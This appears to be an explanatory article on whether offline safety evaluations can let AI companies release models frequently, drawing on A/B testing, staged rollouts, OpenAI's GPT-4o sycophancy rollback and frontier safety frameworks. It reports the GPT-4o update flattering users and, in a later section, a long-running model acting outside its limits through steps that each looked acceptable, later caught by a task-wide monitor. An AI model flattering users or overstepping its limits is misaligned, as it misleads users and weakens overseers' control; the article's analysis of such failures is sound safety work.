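# Fast AI releases and rigorous safety evaluation: whether offline tests can let companies ship often

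## What are offline gates and online experiments?

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, change their products all the time. They release new models, retrain old ones, and reword the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Any of these changes can make the product worse, or dangerous. A company can check for this with an offline evaluation, which tests the changed system without showing its output to real users, or with an online experiment, which gives the new version to some users and compares it with the old one. Online experiments take time and expose people to a version that might be faulty. Offline evaluations avoid that exposure and most of the wait, but they only predict how the new version will perform with real users, and the predictions can be wrong.

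Some argue that a company with good enough forecasts can release often without running long experiments on its users. How strong this argument is depends on what the tests can detect and how bad it would be to miss a problem.

### Testing without users

A candidate is the model, prompt or product change that a company is considering for release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the basic unit of an offline evaluation as a task, which is one test with fixed inputs and stated criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and testers run several trials because a model's answers vary from run to run. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, then scores the results.

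Suppose the candidate is a customer-service agent (an AI system that uses software tools as well as writing text) handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code can check that the refund went through and was no more than $100. Code can't measure whether the agent was kind, so a second language model scores the conversation against written criteria, and people check its scoring from time to time. Code checks are cheap to run and consistent, but they reject good answers in an unexpected form. Scores therefore depend on the test as well as the candidate. Anthropic found a benchmark that marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991. After the company fixed that and other faults in the test, and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

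A regression is a change that makes something worse than in the version already in use. Regression tests cover what the product already does well, and the current version should pass nearly all of them so that any drop is easy to see. Capability tests instead start with tasks the system mostly fails, to leave room for improvement.

None of this stops a release by itself. For that, a company needs a release gate, a rule that blocks the release unless the candidate passes stated tests. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives an example. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, scans that code for passwords and keys that programmers have left in it by accident. The scanner raises many false alarms, and a team wanted a large language model (LLM) to filter them out. Because the model might also filter out real leaks, the team set a limit in advance on how far recall,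 the share of real leaks that the system still catches, could fall. A candidate that stayed within the limit would beat one that broke it, even if the second removed many more false alarms. The team reran the evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the inputs.

The resulting candidate cut false alarms by 95% on the offline dataset while keeping recall within the limit. GitHub treated this as enough evidence to start an online experiment, but not as proof of how the system would behave in use. The strong version of the argument for fast release would need evidence closer to proof.

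### Testing with users

In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the results for the two groups. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company tests Copilot, its tool for suggesting code. Candidate versions go through offline evaluations, then a trial by developers inside the company and at its partners, then an A/B test. GitHub ships a candidate only if the improvement is statistically significant. An A/B test compares the groups only on the metrics the company chose to collect. GitHub originally aimed to maximise Copilot's acceptance rate (how often programmers take a suggestion), but found that this could favour short, simple suggestions over useful ones. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters remain in the code later.

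A staged rollout looks similar, but its main purpose is to limit damage. The company releases the candidate to a small share of users first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Software engineers call the first stage a canary. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% in a full release. This also makes monitoring, the continuous measurement of a live system, more difficult. An overall error rate of 1% can be hard to distinguish from normal variation, so the company has to measure the new version separately. Some faults appear only under heavy load or after many varied requests, so the company also needs a soak period, a fixed wait at one stage of the rollout. Google notes that a team that releases every day can't run each canary for a week,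 at least if it runs one at a time.

If the numbers look bad, the company rolls back to the earlier version. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback*, written for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends setting the conditions for a rollback in advance and letting software trigger it. This suits a web server, which either returns a page or fails to, better than it suits a language model. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk that drew on Microsoft's work on Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) pointed out that a new model or prompt rarely gives a clear signal of working or broken. It makes some answers better and some worse, so a regression shows up only in the aggregate over many users' requests.

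(There are hybrids. A company can replay real requests to a candidate and throw the answers away, so that the inputs are real and no user sees the output.)

### One candidate's path through OpenAI's review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combined these methods for ChatGPT in May 2025. OpenAI published it just after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had passed the review but turned out to flatter users.

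The candidate in such a case was a "mainline update", a retrained version of a model already in use. OpenAI had released five major ones for GPT-4o in about a year. Its researchers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for launch.

OpenAI first ran that candidate through offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experts inside the company also spent time talking to it, in sessions they called "vibe checks", to catch what the automated tests and A/B tests might miss.

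Most of OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a launch concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, it checked whether the release could enable severe harm, such as through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Frontier models and risky new product features also got red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the system to find its weak points. A routine update to an existing model would not necessarily get the severe-harm checks or red teaming.

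If a candidate still looked good after these steps, OpenAI gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test. It examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and patterns of use.

OpenAI called only its safety evaluations "blocking". It also had tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but had used them more to track progress over time than to stop a launch. People made a judgement based on the general offline scores, experts' impressions and A/B results, and could weigh one against another. For the GPT-4o update, the scores were good and test users were happy, but a few experts thought that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it. So in May 2025 the ChatGPT review was a gate for some dangers but only advisory for nearly everything else.

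OpenAI promised to change this by treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. The rules for severe dangers have since become stricter too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own employees, and again before it reaches the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a given setting. It concedes that these requirements slow its releases.

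### What each method can and cannot show

Anthropic has compared the main methods, and its assessment comes to roughly this:

| Method | What it can show | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | How a candidate does on thousands of fixed scenarios, repeatably, with no user affected | Gives false confidence if the scenarios don't match real use; needs constant upkeep |
| Production monitoring | How the system really behaves at scale, including faults that invented tests miss | Users meet the problem first; signals are noisy and come with no answer key |
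| A/B test | Whether users fare better, for example by finishing tasks or coming back | Needs days or weeks and enough traffic; gives little sign of why a number moved |
| User feedback | Problems that nobody anticipated, with real examples | Sparse and self-selected; tilts toward severe problems; rarely explains the cause |
| Reading transcripts by hand | Subtle faults of quality | Slow, patchy, and dependent on who is reading |
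| Structured grading by trained people | The best available judgement on subjective work | Expensive, hard to repeat often, and the graders disagree |

Of these methods, only automated evaluation is quick enough to run on every change, so the argument for fast release relies on it. But it can only test for failures that somebody has already seen or thought of, and running it faster doesn't change that. Monitoring and feedback can reveal failures that nobody thought of, but only after users have encountered them.

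Anthropic suggests combining methods, following the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer has holes but the next layer should catch a fault that gets through. This works to the extent that the holes are in different places. The flattering GPT-4o update passed both the offline evaluations and the A/B test because neither measured flattery properly. Both rewarded pleasing answers, so together they gave little more protection against this fault than one would have.

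### Kinds of release

The smallest kind of release changes a system prompt or setting and leaves the model the same, but it can still have a large effect on users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two examples from the spring of 2026 in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen. In April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Both changes had gone through internal testing, but both made the product worse for users, and Anthropic reversed them, the second after four days. It has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade away intelligence.

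Retraining an existing model, as in the GPT-4o updates, is a bigger change because it can alter behaviour unintentionally. A wholly new model is a bigger change still, because it may have abilities that no earlier model had, and the old regression tests provide little information about those.

(Output can also change when the company has made no release in any of these senses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of degraded answers to faults in the systems that run Claude, with the models themselves unchanged.)

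The kind of release affects how much testing a company's rules require. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe dangers, every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally must be tested for dangerous capabilities. An incremental update needs these tests only if its capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly significant amount. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the company needs a quicker test to detect such an increase, or it won't know that the full tests are due. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting it, after a model named Astra came near the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability.

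### Kinds of fault

Most failures are ordinary: the model flatters users, rambles, loses track of the task, invents a reference, or writes worse code than it did last week. These faults annoy people and sometimes hurt them, but a company can usually stop them quickly once it notices. For example, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

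OpenAI counts a risk as severe if it could cause the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under its 2025 framework, it tracks three areas where AI might contribute to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. One of its criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of these areas, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deployment, or during development if the model reaches "Critical".

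Developers test for ordinary faults by measuring how often they happen to typical users, but for severe risks they need to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound. An A/B test would be close to useless for severe risks, because hardly anyone in a small sample of users is trying to build a weapon, and someone who got help with one would have no reason to press thumbs-down.

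This is why the case for fast release could succeed for ordinary faults and fail for severe risks. When the offline gate misses an ordinary fault, some users get bad answers for some days, and a staged rollout reduces how many users are affected. The gate doesn't have to be excellent, because monitoring and rollback limit the harm from what it misses. This reasoning assumes that harm grows in proportion to exposure and ends with the rollback. Google notes that its own version of the calculation does not cover incidents such as a data leak, and a leak is mild compared with the most severe risks. If one user in the first 5% gets working help with a pathogen, keeping the other 95% on the old model does little to reduce the harm. Monitoring can still catch some attackers before they finish, and a company can restrict a dangerous model to people it trusts, but it cannot acceptably experiment on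 the public to check whether its offline tests were right about such risks.

The kind of release matters for a similar reason. A company can undo a prompt change almost at once, and a new prompt seldom gives the model new abilities. A new model might have new abilities, and if the company publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model), it can't undo the release, because anyone can copy and run them.

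Many harms fall between the two classes. OpenAI's concerns about the GPT-4o update included mental health and emotional over-reliance. If a flattering model talks someone into a rash decision, the harm is far below the threshold of thousands of deaths, but rolling back the model doesn't help that person.

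## Why might a good gate make releases faster?

The argument for relying on an offline gate to release faster has five premises:

1. The gate's verdict predicts how the candidate will behave in live use.
2. The gate's tests cover the harms that matter.
3. The company can rerun the gate quickly and cheaply.
4. People obey the gate.
5. If the gate misses a fault, the company can undo the release before the fault does much harm.

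If all five are true, a company can release often, without long experiments on its users, and be about as safe as a company that releases slowly.

Prediction and coverage can fail separately. A set of mathematics problems could predict very well how a model does at mathematics in live use without showing whether the model flatters people. A test can also address the right harm but use questions so artificial that its results don't predict how the model behaves in real use.

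Speed and cost matter because a team runs the gate many times per release. GitHub changes one major thing at a time so it knows which change caused a result. A new prompt and a new model therefore need at least three runs: one for the prompt, one for the model and one for the two together. If each run took three weeks, the company would again have to wait weeks to release.

Obedience is the simplest premise. A gate that managers can overrule whenever a launch is urgent protects users only when the launch isn't urgent.

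Companies still need to be able to roll back releases, because nobody claims to have a perfect gate and frequent releases create more chances for a fault to get through. If 2% of the releases that pass have a serious fault, a company that releases four times a year has about an 8% chance of at least one bad release a year, while a company that releases every week has a 65% chance. The weekly releases are probably smaller and less risky, but the 2% would have to fall to about 0.15% to keep the yearly number of bad releases the same. Somebody also has to notice a fault before the company can undo the release, so even a company that trusts its offline tests has to keep monitoring its live system.

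Some of these requirements conflict. Adding tests improves coverage, but it also makes the gate slower and causes more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails 5% of harmless candidates, 64% of harmless candidates will fail at least one test. People who see that many false alarms will start to ignore the gate.

### Who makes the case

In January 2026, Anthropic claimed that when a stronger model comes out, teams with evaluations can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. A team with an evaluation suite already has the old model's error rate, speed and cost per task on a fixed set of tasks. It can run the new model on the same tasks, adjust its prompts and decide whether to upgrade. A team without a suite waits for complaints, reproduces each fault by hand, fixes it and hopes nothing else broke.

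*Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system at Descript, which makes video-editing software with an AI agent. Whenever the model changes, the system replays real users' projects and produces figures for quality, cost, delay, errors and token use (the amount of text the model processes) in under six hours.

GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, aims to validate a new model within 5 business days if it already works with the vendor and 15 if it doesn't. It measures itself against these targets only for open-source models, because it can't control how quickly other providers reply. When a new company hosts a model for GitLab's customers, a 30-day notice period also applies, which faster evaluation wouldn't shorten.

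These are practitioners' claims, and none is a measured comparison. Anthropic doesn't say how many teams it observed or how long each one took. Teams that build evaluations early might also have better engineers or more money. Anthropic also sells models, so it benefits when customers switch to new ones quickly. Descript's figure comes from the summary of a talk at Anthropic's developer conference. The summary doesn't include how long Descript took before, or how often the six-hour results were right. GitLab's numbers are goals.

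The claims also leave out some of the work. According to Anthropic, the team behind Bolt, an AI agent already in wide use, took three months to build its evaluation system. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the transcripts. A quick answer can also be wrong. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo had to build a new evaluation to see them.

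A ready-made test suite probably saves time, but this supports only the premise about speed and cost.

 Whether the resulting verdicts are right, and whether anyone acts on them, are separate matters.

### What an online test costs

Suppose that the current version of a chatbot gives 10 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, and that a candidate would give 15. These rates are invented, but they show how large an A/B test has to be. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each group is

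n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate of harmful replies, here 0.0001, and p₂ is the new one, 0.00015. The 7.84 sets how sure the company wants to be. It equals (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. At that significance level, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the two versions were equally harmful. At that power, it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five.

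The numerator is about 0.00025 and the denominator is 0.0000000025, so n is about 784,000 conversations per group. By the end of the test, the candidate will have given about 118 harmful replies, about 39 more than the old version would have given to the same people.

The numbers change a lot with the size of the rise:

| Harmful replies per 100,000 | Conversations per group | Harmful replies in the test group | Extra harmful replies |
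|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 | 47 | 24 |
| 10 to 15 | 784,000 | 118 | 39 |
| 10 to 11 | 16.5 million | 1,800 | 165 |

A subtle regression does less harm per conversation than an obvious one, but the test needs so many more conversations to detect it that the total harm is greater.

The wait depends on traffic. If the product has a million conversations a day and the company gives the candidate 1% of them, the test for a rise from 10 to 15 takes 78 days. With 10% of the traffic, it takes about 8. Common faults are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise in thumbs-down ratings from 5% to 6% of conversations takes only about 8,100 conversations per group, which is less than a day's worth even at 1%. The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but ten conversations with one user provide less information than ten with different users, so a real test would need more conversations.

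In an offline replay of 784,000 recorded conversations, no user sees the candidate's answers, and the duration depends on computing power rather than traffic. But a grader still has to find about 118 harmful replies, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would also raise nearly 800 false alarms. A replay is also less realistic than a live test, because the recorded users were responding to the old model.

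The A/B test leads to 39 extra harmful replies over 78 days, but skipping it would lead to more. If the company released this candidate to all its users, a million conversations a day would produce 50 extra harmful replies every day until somebody noticed.

The gate prevents harm by catching bad candidates before an A/B test or a full release. Skipping the A/B test once a candidate has passed saves time but adds risk, so it is worthwhile only if serious faults rarely get past the gate, or if the company would notice and reverse them very quickly. GitHub treated a good offline result for its secret scanner as grounds for starting an online experiment rather than a reason to skip it.

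### Do fast and stable releases go together?

Software companies faced a similar question before language models existed. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. In the foreword to its 2025 annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls that companies once released software as rarely as once a year because each release took hundreds of error-prone manual steps. The 2013 research suggested that reliability required smaller and far more frequent releases. One likely reason is that when a small change breaks something, engineers have fewer places to look for the cause. Kim includes automated testing among the things a team needs to work this way, which is close to the argument for gates.

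For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July and interviewed 78 people over the preceding year. DORA measures throughput by how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

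DORA sorted respondents into seven groups. Two of them, each with about 20% of the total, delivered quickly and had few failures. DORA takes this as strong evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

That seems too strong. Another 15% worked in teams that were stable but slow, 11% in teams that delivered regular updates from unstable systems, and 7% in teams that did valuable work but were slow and unstable. DORA cites this last group as a warning about speed without stability, although by its own description those teams weren't fast. The groups show that a team can be fast and stable at once, but not that a particular team would become more stable, or even stay as stable, if it released more often.

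DORA's survey can't show whether good tests make releases faster, because each person answered once and DORA didn't follow teams as they sped up. Good automated tests might make a team both fast and stable. But a team with a simple, reliable product might also release more often because each release carries little risk. When DORA estimates the effects of AI use, it maps the causes it assumes and adjusts for those that could distort the comparison. It still describes the results as comparisons limited by observational data, because it can only adjust for causes that its researchers thought of and measured.

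These findings are also hard to apply to AI models because DORA's main measure of failure counts deployments that need immediate intervention. If a new model gives slightly worse advice and nobody notices for a month, the deployment counts as a success.

The surveys' findings on AI tools that help programmers produce changes faster are more worrying. In 2024, DORA estimated that every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work (the report's summary gives 95%), and AI adoption was associated with higher throughput. People who used and trusted AI more reported better code but also more instability than similar people who relied on it less. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because DORA redesigned its measure of AI adoption. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025)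 that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability, because companies are always under pressure to move faster.

DORA tested whether AI adoption weakened the link between instability and bad outcomes, and found no evidence that it did. Instability still went with worse products and more burnout. This is some evidence against the hope that missed faults do little harm when a team can roll back quickly, but it is indirect, because DORA did not test the effect of fast rollback.

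DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) still defines high performance as high throughput with low instability. InfoQ (2026) reports that it also warns of an "instability tax", because more code arriving faster can overwhelm a company's deployment systems and manual reviews. For budgeting, the report's sample calculator assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. That rise is not a measured result, but even a small rise matters when volume also grows. A team that went from 100 deployments with a 5% failure rate to 150 with a 6% failure rate would have nine failures instead of five.

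Google Cloud advises companies to expand their testing and approval processes so that they can check changes as fast as programmers finish them. Otherwise, finished changes pile up waiting to be checked.

### Learning from live use

People who argue for gates treat exposing users to a new version as a drawback. OpenAI has long argued that companies also learn things about safety from this exposure that no offline test could show them. It began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, and later wrote that it had learned from this about uses and abuses that it couldn't have discovered otherwise.

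OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this approach iterative deployment and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" if AI progresses gradually. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so developers can apply lessons from each one to the next and society has time to adapt. If powerful AI instead arrived in one sudden jump, experience with today's systems would be of limited help, and developers would need to practice by treating those systems with outsized caution.

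OpenAI contrasts this with its earlier caution over GPT-2, which it initially held back for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputes the contrast. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reports that he considers the GPT-2 release iterative deployment already, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. If he is right, a company can learn from live use while holding a model back, and such learning isn't in itself an argument for speed.

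OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a better example of what live use can reveal. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model sometimes acted outside its limits in ways that the existing evaluations had missed. In a long task, each step can look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence does something nobody would have approved, and a short test may not contain this kind of failure.

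OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious case of the model getting round its safeguards over the next several weeks. OpenAI was assessing its own work, and the model didn't always attempt the same bad action again in the replays.

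This episode is evidence against the premise that a gate covers the harms that matter, since a developer with a large testing operation missed a whole kind of failure. It also shows how gates and live learning can work together. Live use revealed the failures, and offline tests then let OpenAI check its repairs without waiting for them to recur. The first exposure was limited to OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic likewise advises teams to turn failures that users report into test cases, and Zhu and Arasanipalai describe Descript using signs of user dissatisfaction to guide development.

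The combined approach is easier to defend than the original argument because it only requires the company to add tests for new failures faster than new failures appear, not to build a gate that covers everything in advance. But adding tests takes time, because somebody has to notice each failure, work out what happened and write a test for it. If a model with new abilities comes out before they have finished, the gate will still be checking for the previous model's faults. Learning from live use therefore supports frequent small changes much better than frequent new models.

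Live use is a bad way to learn about severe risks, and OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. For those models, it suggests testing in secure settings, restricting access to trusted users, or releasing the model's outputs rather than the model itself.

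## How often do AI companies release, and how much testing does each release get?

Anthropic released five models between 9 June and 28 September 2026: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. That works out at one every 28 days. (The first lasted three days before the US government pulled it, as Pritchard (2026), in *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*, reports.)

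The next batch of releases came in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which takes its dates from the companies' announcements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, 75 days after its previous Astra model, GPT-6 Astra.

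Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in an Indian newspaper, counts 44 major models from four companies in 2026 up to 18 November:

| Company | Models released in 2026 | Average days per model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 27 |
| Google | 11 | 29 |
| Meta | 7 | 46 |

Twelve of the 44 releases came out in the last six weeks of that period, more than twice the rate of the months before. Ten of OpenAI's 14 releases came out in July or later.

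These counts depend on how one defines a model. OpenAI's 14 include three variants of GPT-5.6, all from July. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only vetted organisations can use it. A company can reuse many of the underlying model's test results for both versions, but it still has to test each set of safeguards.

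A new version number doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model either. A better guide is the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many test results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The leader then changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest of the later leaders, for just over three months.

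The seven-week median covers the whole industry, so no single company has to release that often to maintain it. But if a company finished a record-breaking model and tested it for six months, at the median pace other models would set three or four new records before anyone could use the model.

### Changes between models

Companies change the products around a model much more often than the model itself. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, lists Claude Code versions 2.1.326 to 2.1.330 for the week of 16 to 22 November. The changes included a new way for organisations to sign in and a tool for drawing charts. Ordinary software tests can cover most changes of that sort. But a new version can also change the model's instructions or settings, and two such changes made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. At five versions a week, Anthropic could test each one for a week only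 by testing several at once.

A company can also build a new product on a model it has already tested. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests on a model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, and described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. If so, OpenAI didn't need to measure Astra's knowledge of biology again. But OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model showed that the old results can't cover everything about an always-on agent.

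The tests also change between releases. A week earlier, OpenAI had noted on the card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, nobody could have told whether a later model scored differently because of the model or because of the changed test.

### Which changes trigger a full assessment

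No company repeats every test for every change. Companies' policies on severe risks are the clearest public statement of how they choose which tests to repeat, but these policies barely cover everyday faults such as flattery.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company still used it to classify GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. Besides new frontier models, OpenAI gives these examples:

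- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights
- a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, on the same condition as an incremental update: an unexpectedly large rise in capabilities

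If it isn't clear whether a model falls under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides. According to a footnote, versions derived from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures. That exemption is less useful to OpenAI now that its best models are above the threshold. For example, a small model derived from GPT-6 Astra wouldn't qualify, because Astra reached "Critical" for cyber capability.

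OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on every covered model. These are automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model might be dangerous. As a made-up example, suppose the threshold on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is 60%. If a model scores 45%, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model is below "High" and recommend nothing further. If it scores 65%, the group can treat the model as "High" and require safeguards, or it can ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that might involve experts attacking the model, outside evaluators, or work in a real biology laboratory.

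*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, describes OpenAI's safety tests as a mix of ones that take few resources to run and rigorous ones that the company runs less often. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and wants tests that keep up.

The arrangement saves a great deal of work if the automated tests are right. But usually only a high score prompts a closer look, so if an automated test misses a dangerous capability, OpenAI has no reason to order the study that would reveal the mistake. To find out how often this happens, the company would have to run deep dives on some models that passed. It promises "periodic" deep dives to validate the automated tests, but it doesn't say how often.

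OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the same division. OpenAI writes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. Yet OpenAI also treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a lower bound can't rule anything out without some assumption about how much more capable the model might be. OpenAI says it adds safety margins to account for this.

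OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It then had to apply the stronger safeguards, but without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. It can often reuse safeguards, and it expects most deployments to need few new ones. For a company in a hurry, this seems a better way to save time than testing less thoroughly, provided the safeguards work.

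Anthropic used to have a numerical rule for when a new model needed a comprehensive assessment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required one if the model was notably more capable than the last model comprehensively assessed. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. After the assessment, Anthropic could release the model if it was far enough below the danger thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the required safeguards were in place.

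When releases are frequent, it matters a lot which earlier model each new version is compared with. Suppose each version uses 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. Each step is far below a fourfold increase, but six steps together give 1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8. A company that compared each version only with its predecessor would never run the full assessment. Anthropic avoided this by comparing each model with the last one it had fully assessed. OpenAI's rule on incremental updates has no stated baseline, but its general test, whether a model might plausibly reach a threshold, gives some protection against small increases adding up.

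In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies on Risk Reports. These assess the overall danger from the company's models and appear every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an explanation of how that model changes the assessment. At the pace of summer 2026, three to six models would come out between reports.

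This makes some sense, since the danger depends on all the models and safeguards a company is using at once, but it also leaves more to Anthropic's judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still largely depend on Anthropic's account of itself. The policy has also changed quickly, reaching version 3.3 by 26 May, about three months after version 3.0.

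Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has also moved from fixed numerical thresholds towards judgement. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in 2026, so its staff often have to decide whether a new version needs another assessment.

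OpenAI's rules will probably change next, since the company has been rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates to 2023, when the highest thresholds were still hypothetical.

### Releasing without much of a gate

At first, Anthropic improved Claude Code quickly using feedback from its own employees and outside users. It added evaluations later, starting with narrow matters such as whether answers were concise and whether the tool edited files properly, and then moving to harder ones such as whether it made code more complicated than necessary. The argument for fast release assumes the opposite order, in which good offline tests come first and speed follows.

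Anthropic thinks new teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing, intuition and "dogfooding" (using their own product at work). Early in development, each change tends to have an obvious effect, so a few people can see whether it helped. This stops working once the product has many users and they begin to report that it feels worse. The team then can't tell a real regression from chance.

A company can ship very fast with almost no checks before release, at least for a while. Claude Code could do so because its early users were programmers, who could inspect the code it wrote for faults and were used to software that breaks. Frequent releases are therefore poor evidence that a company has good offline tests, since a company with bad ones might release just as often.

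Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, trains its Tab model on live traffic. Tab predicts what a programmer will type next. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trains Tab by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs, in this case based on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The method needs data from the version currently being trained, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects users' reactions, trains on them and releases the next. At the time, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours, and Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

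In this arrangement, release is a step in the training process, so a week-long test would stop training for a week. An automated gate that runs in minutes could still fit in. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them 28% more often.

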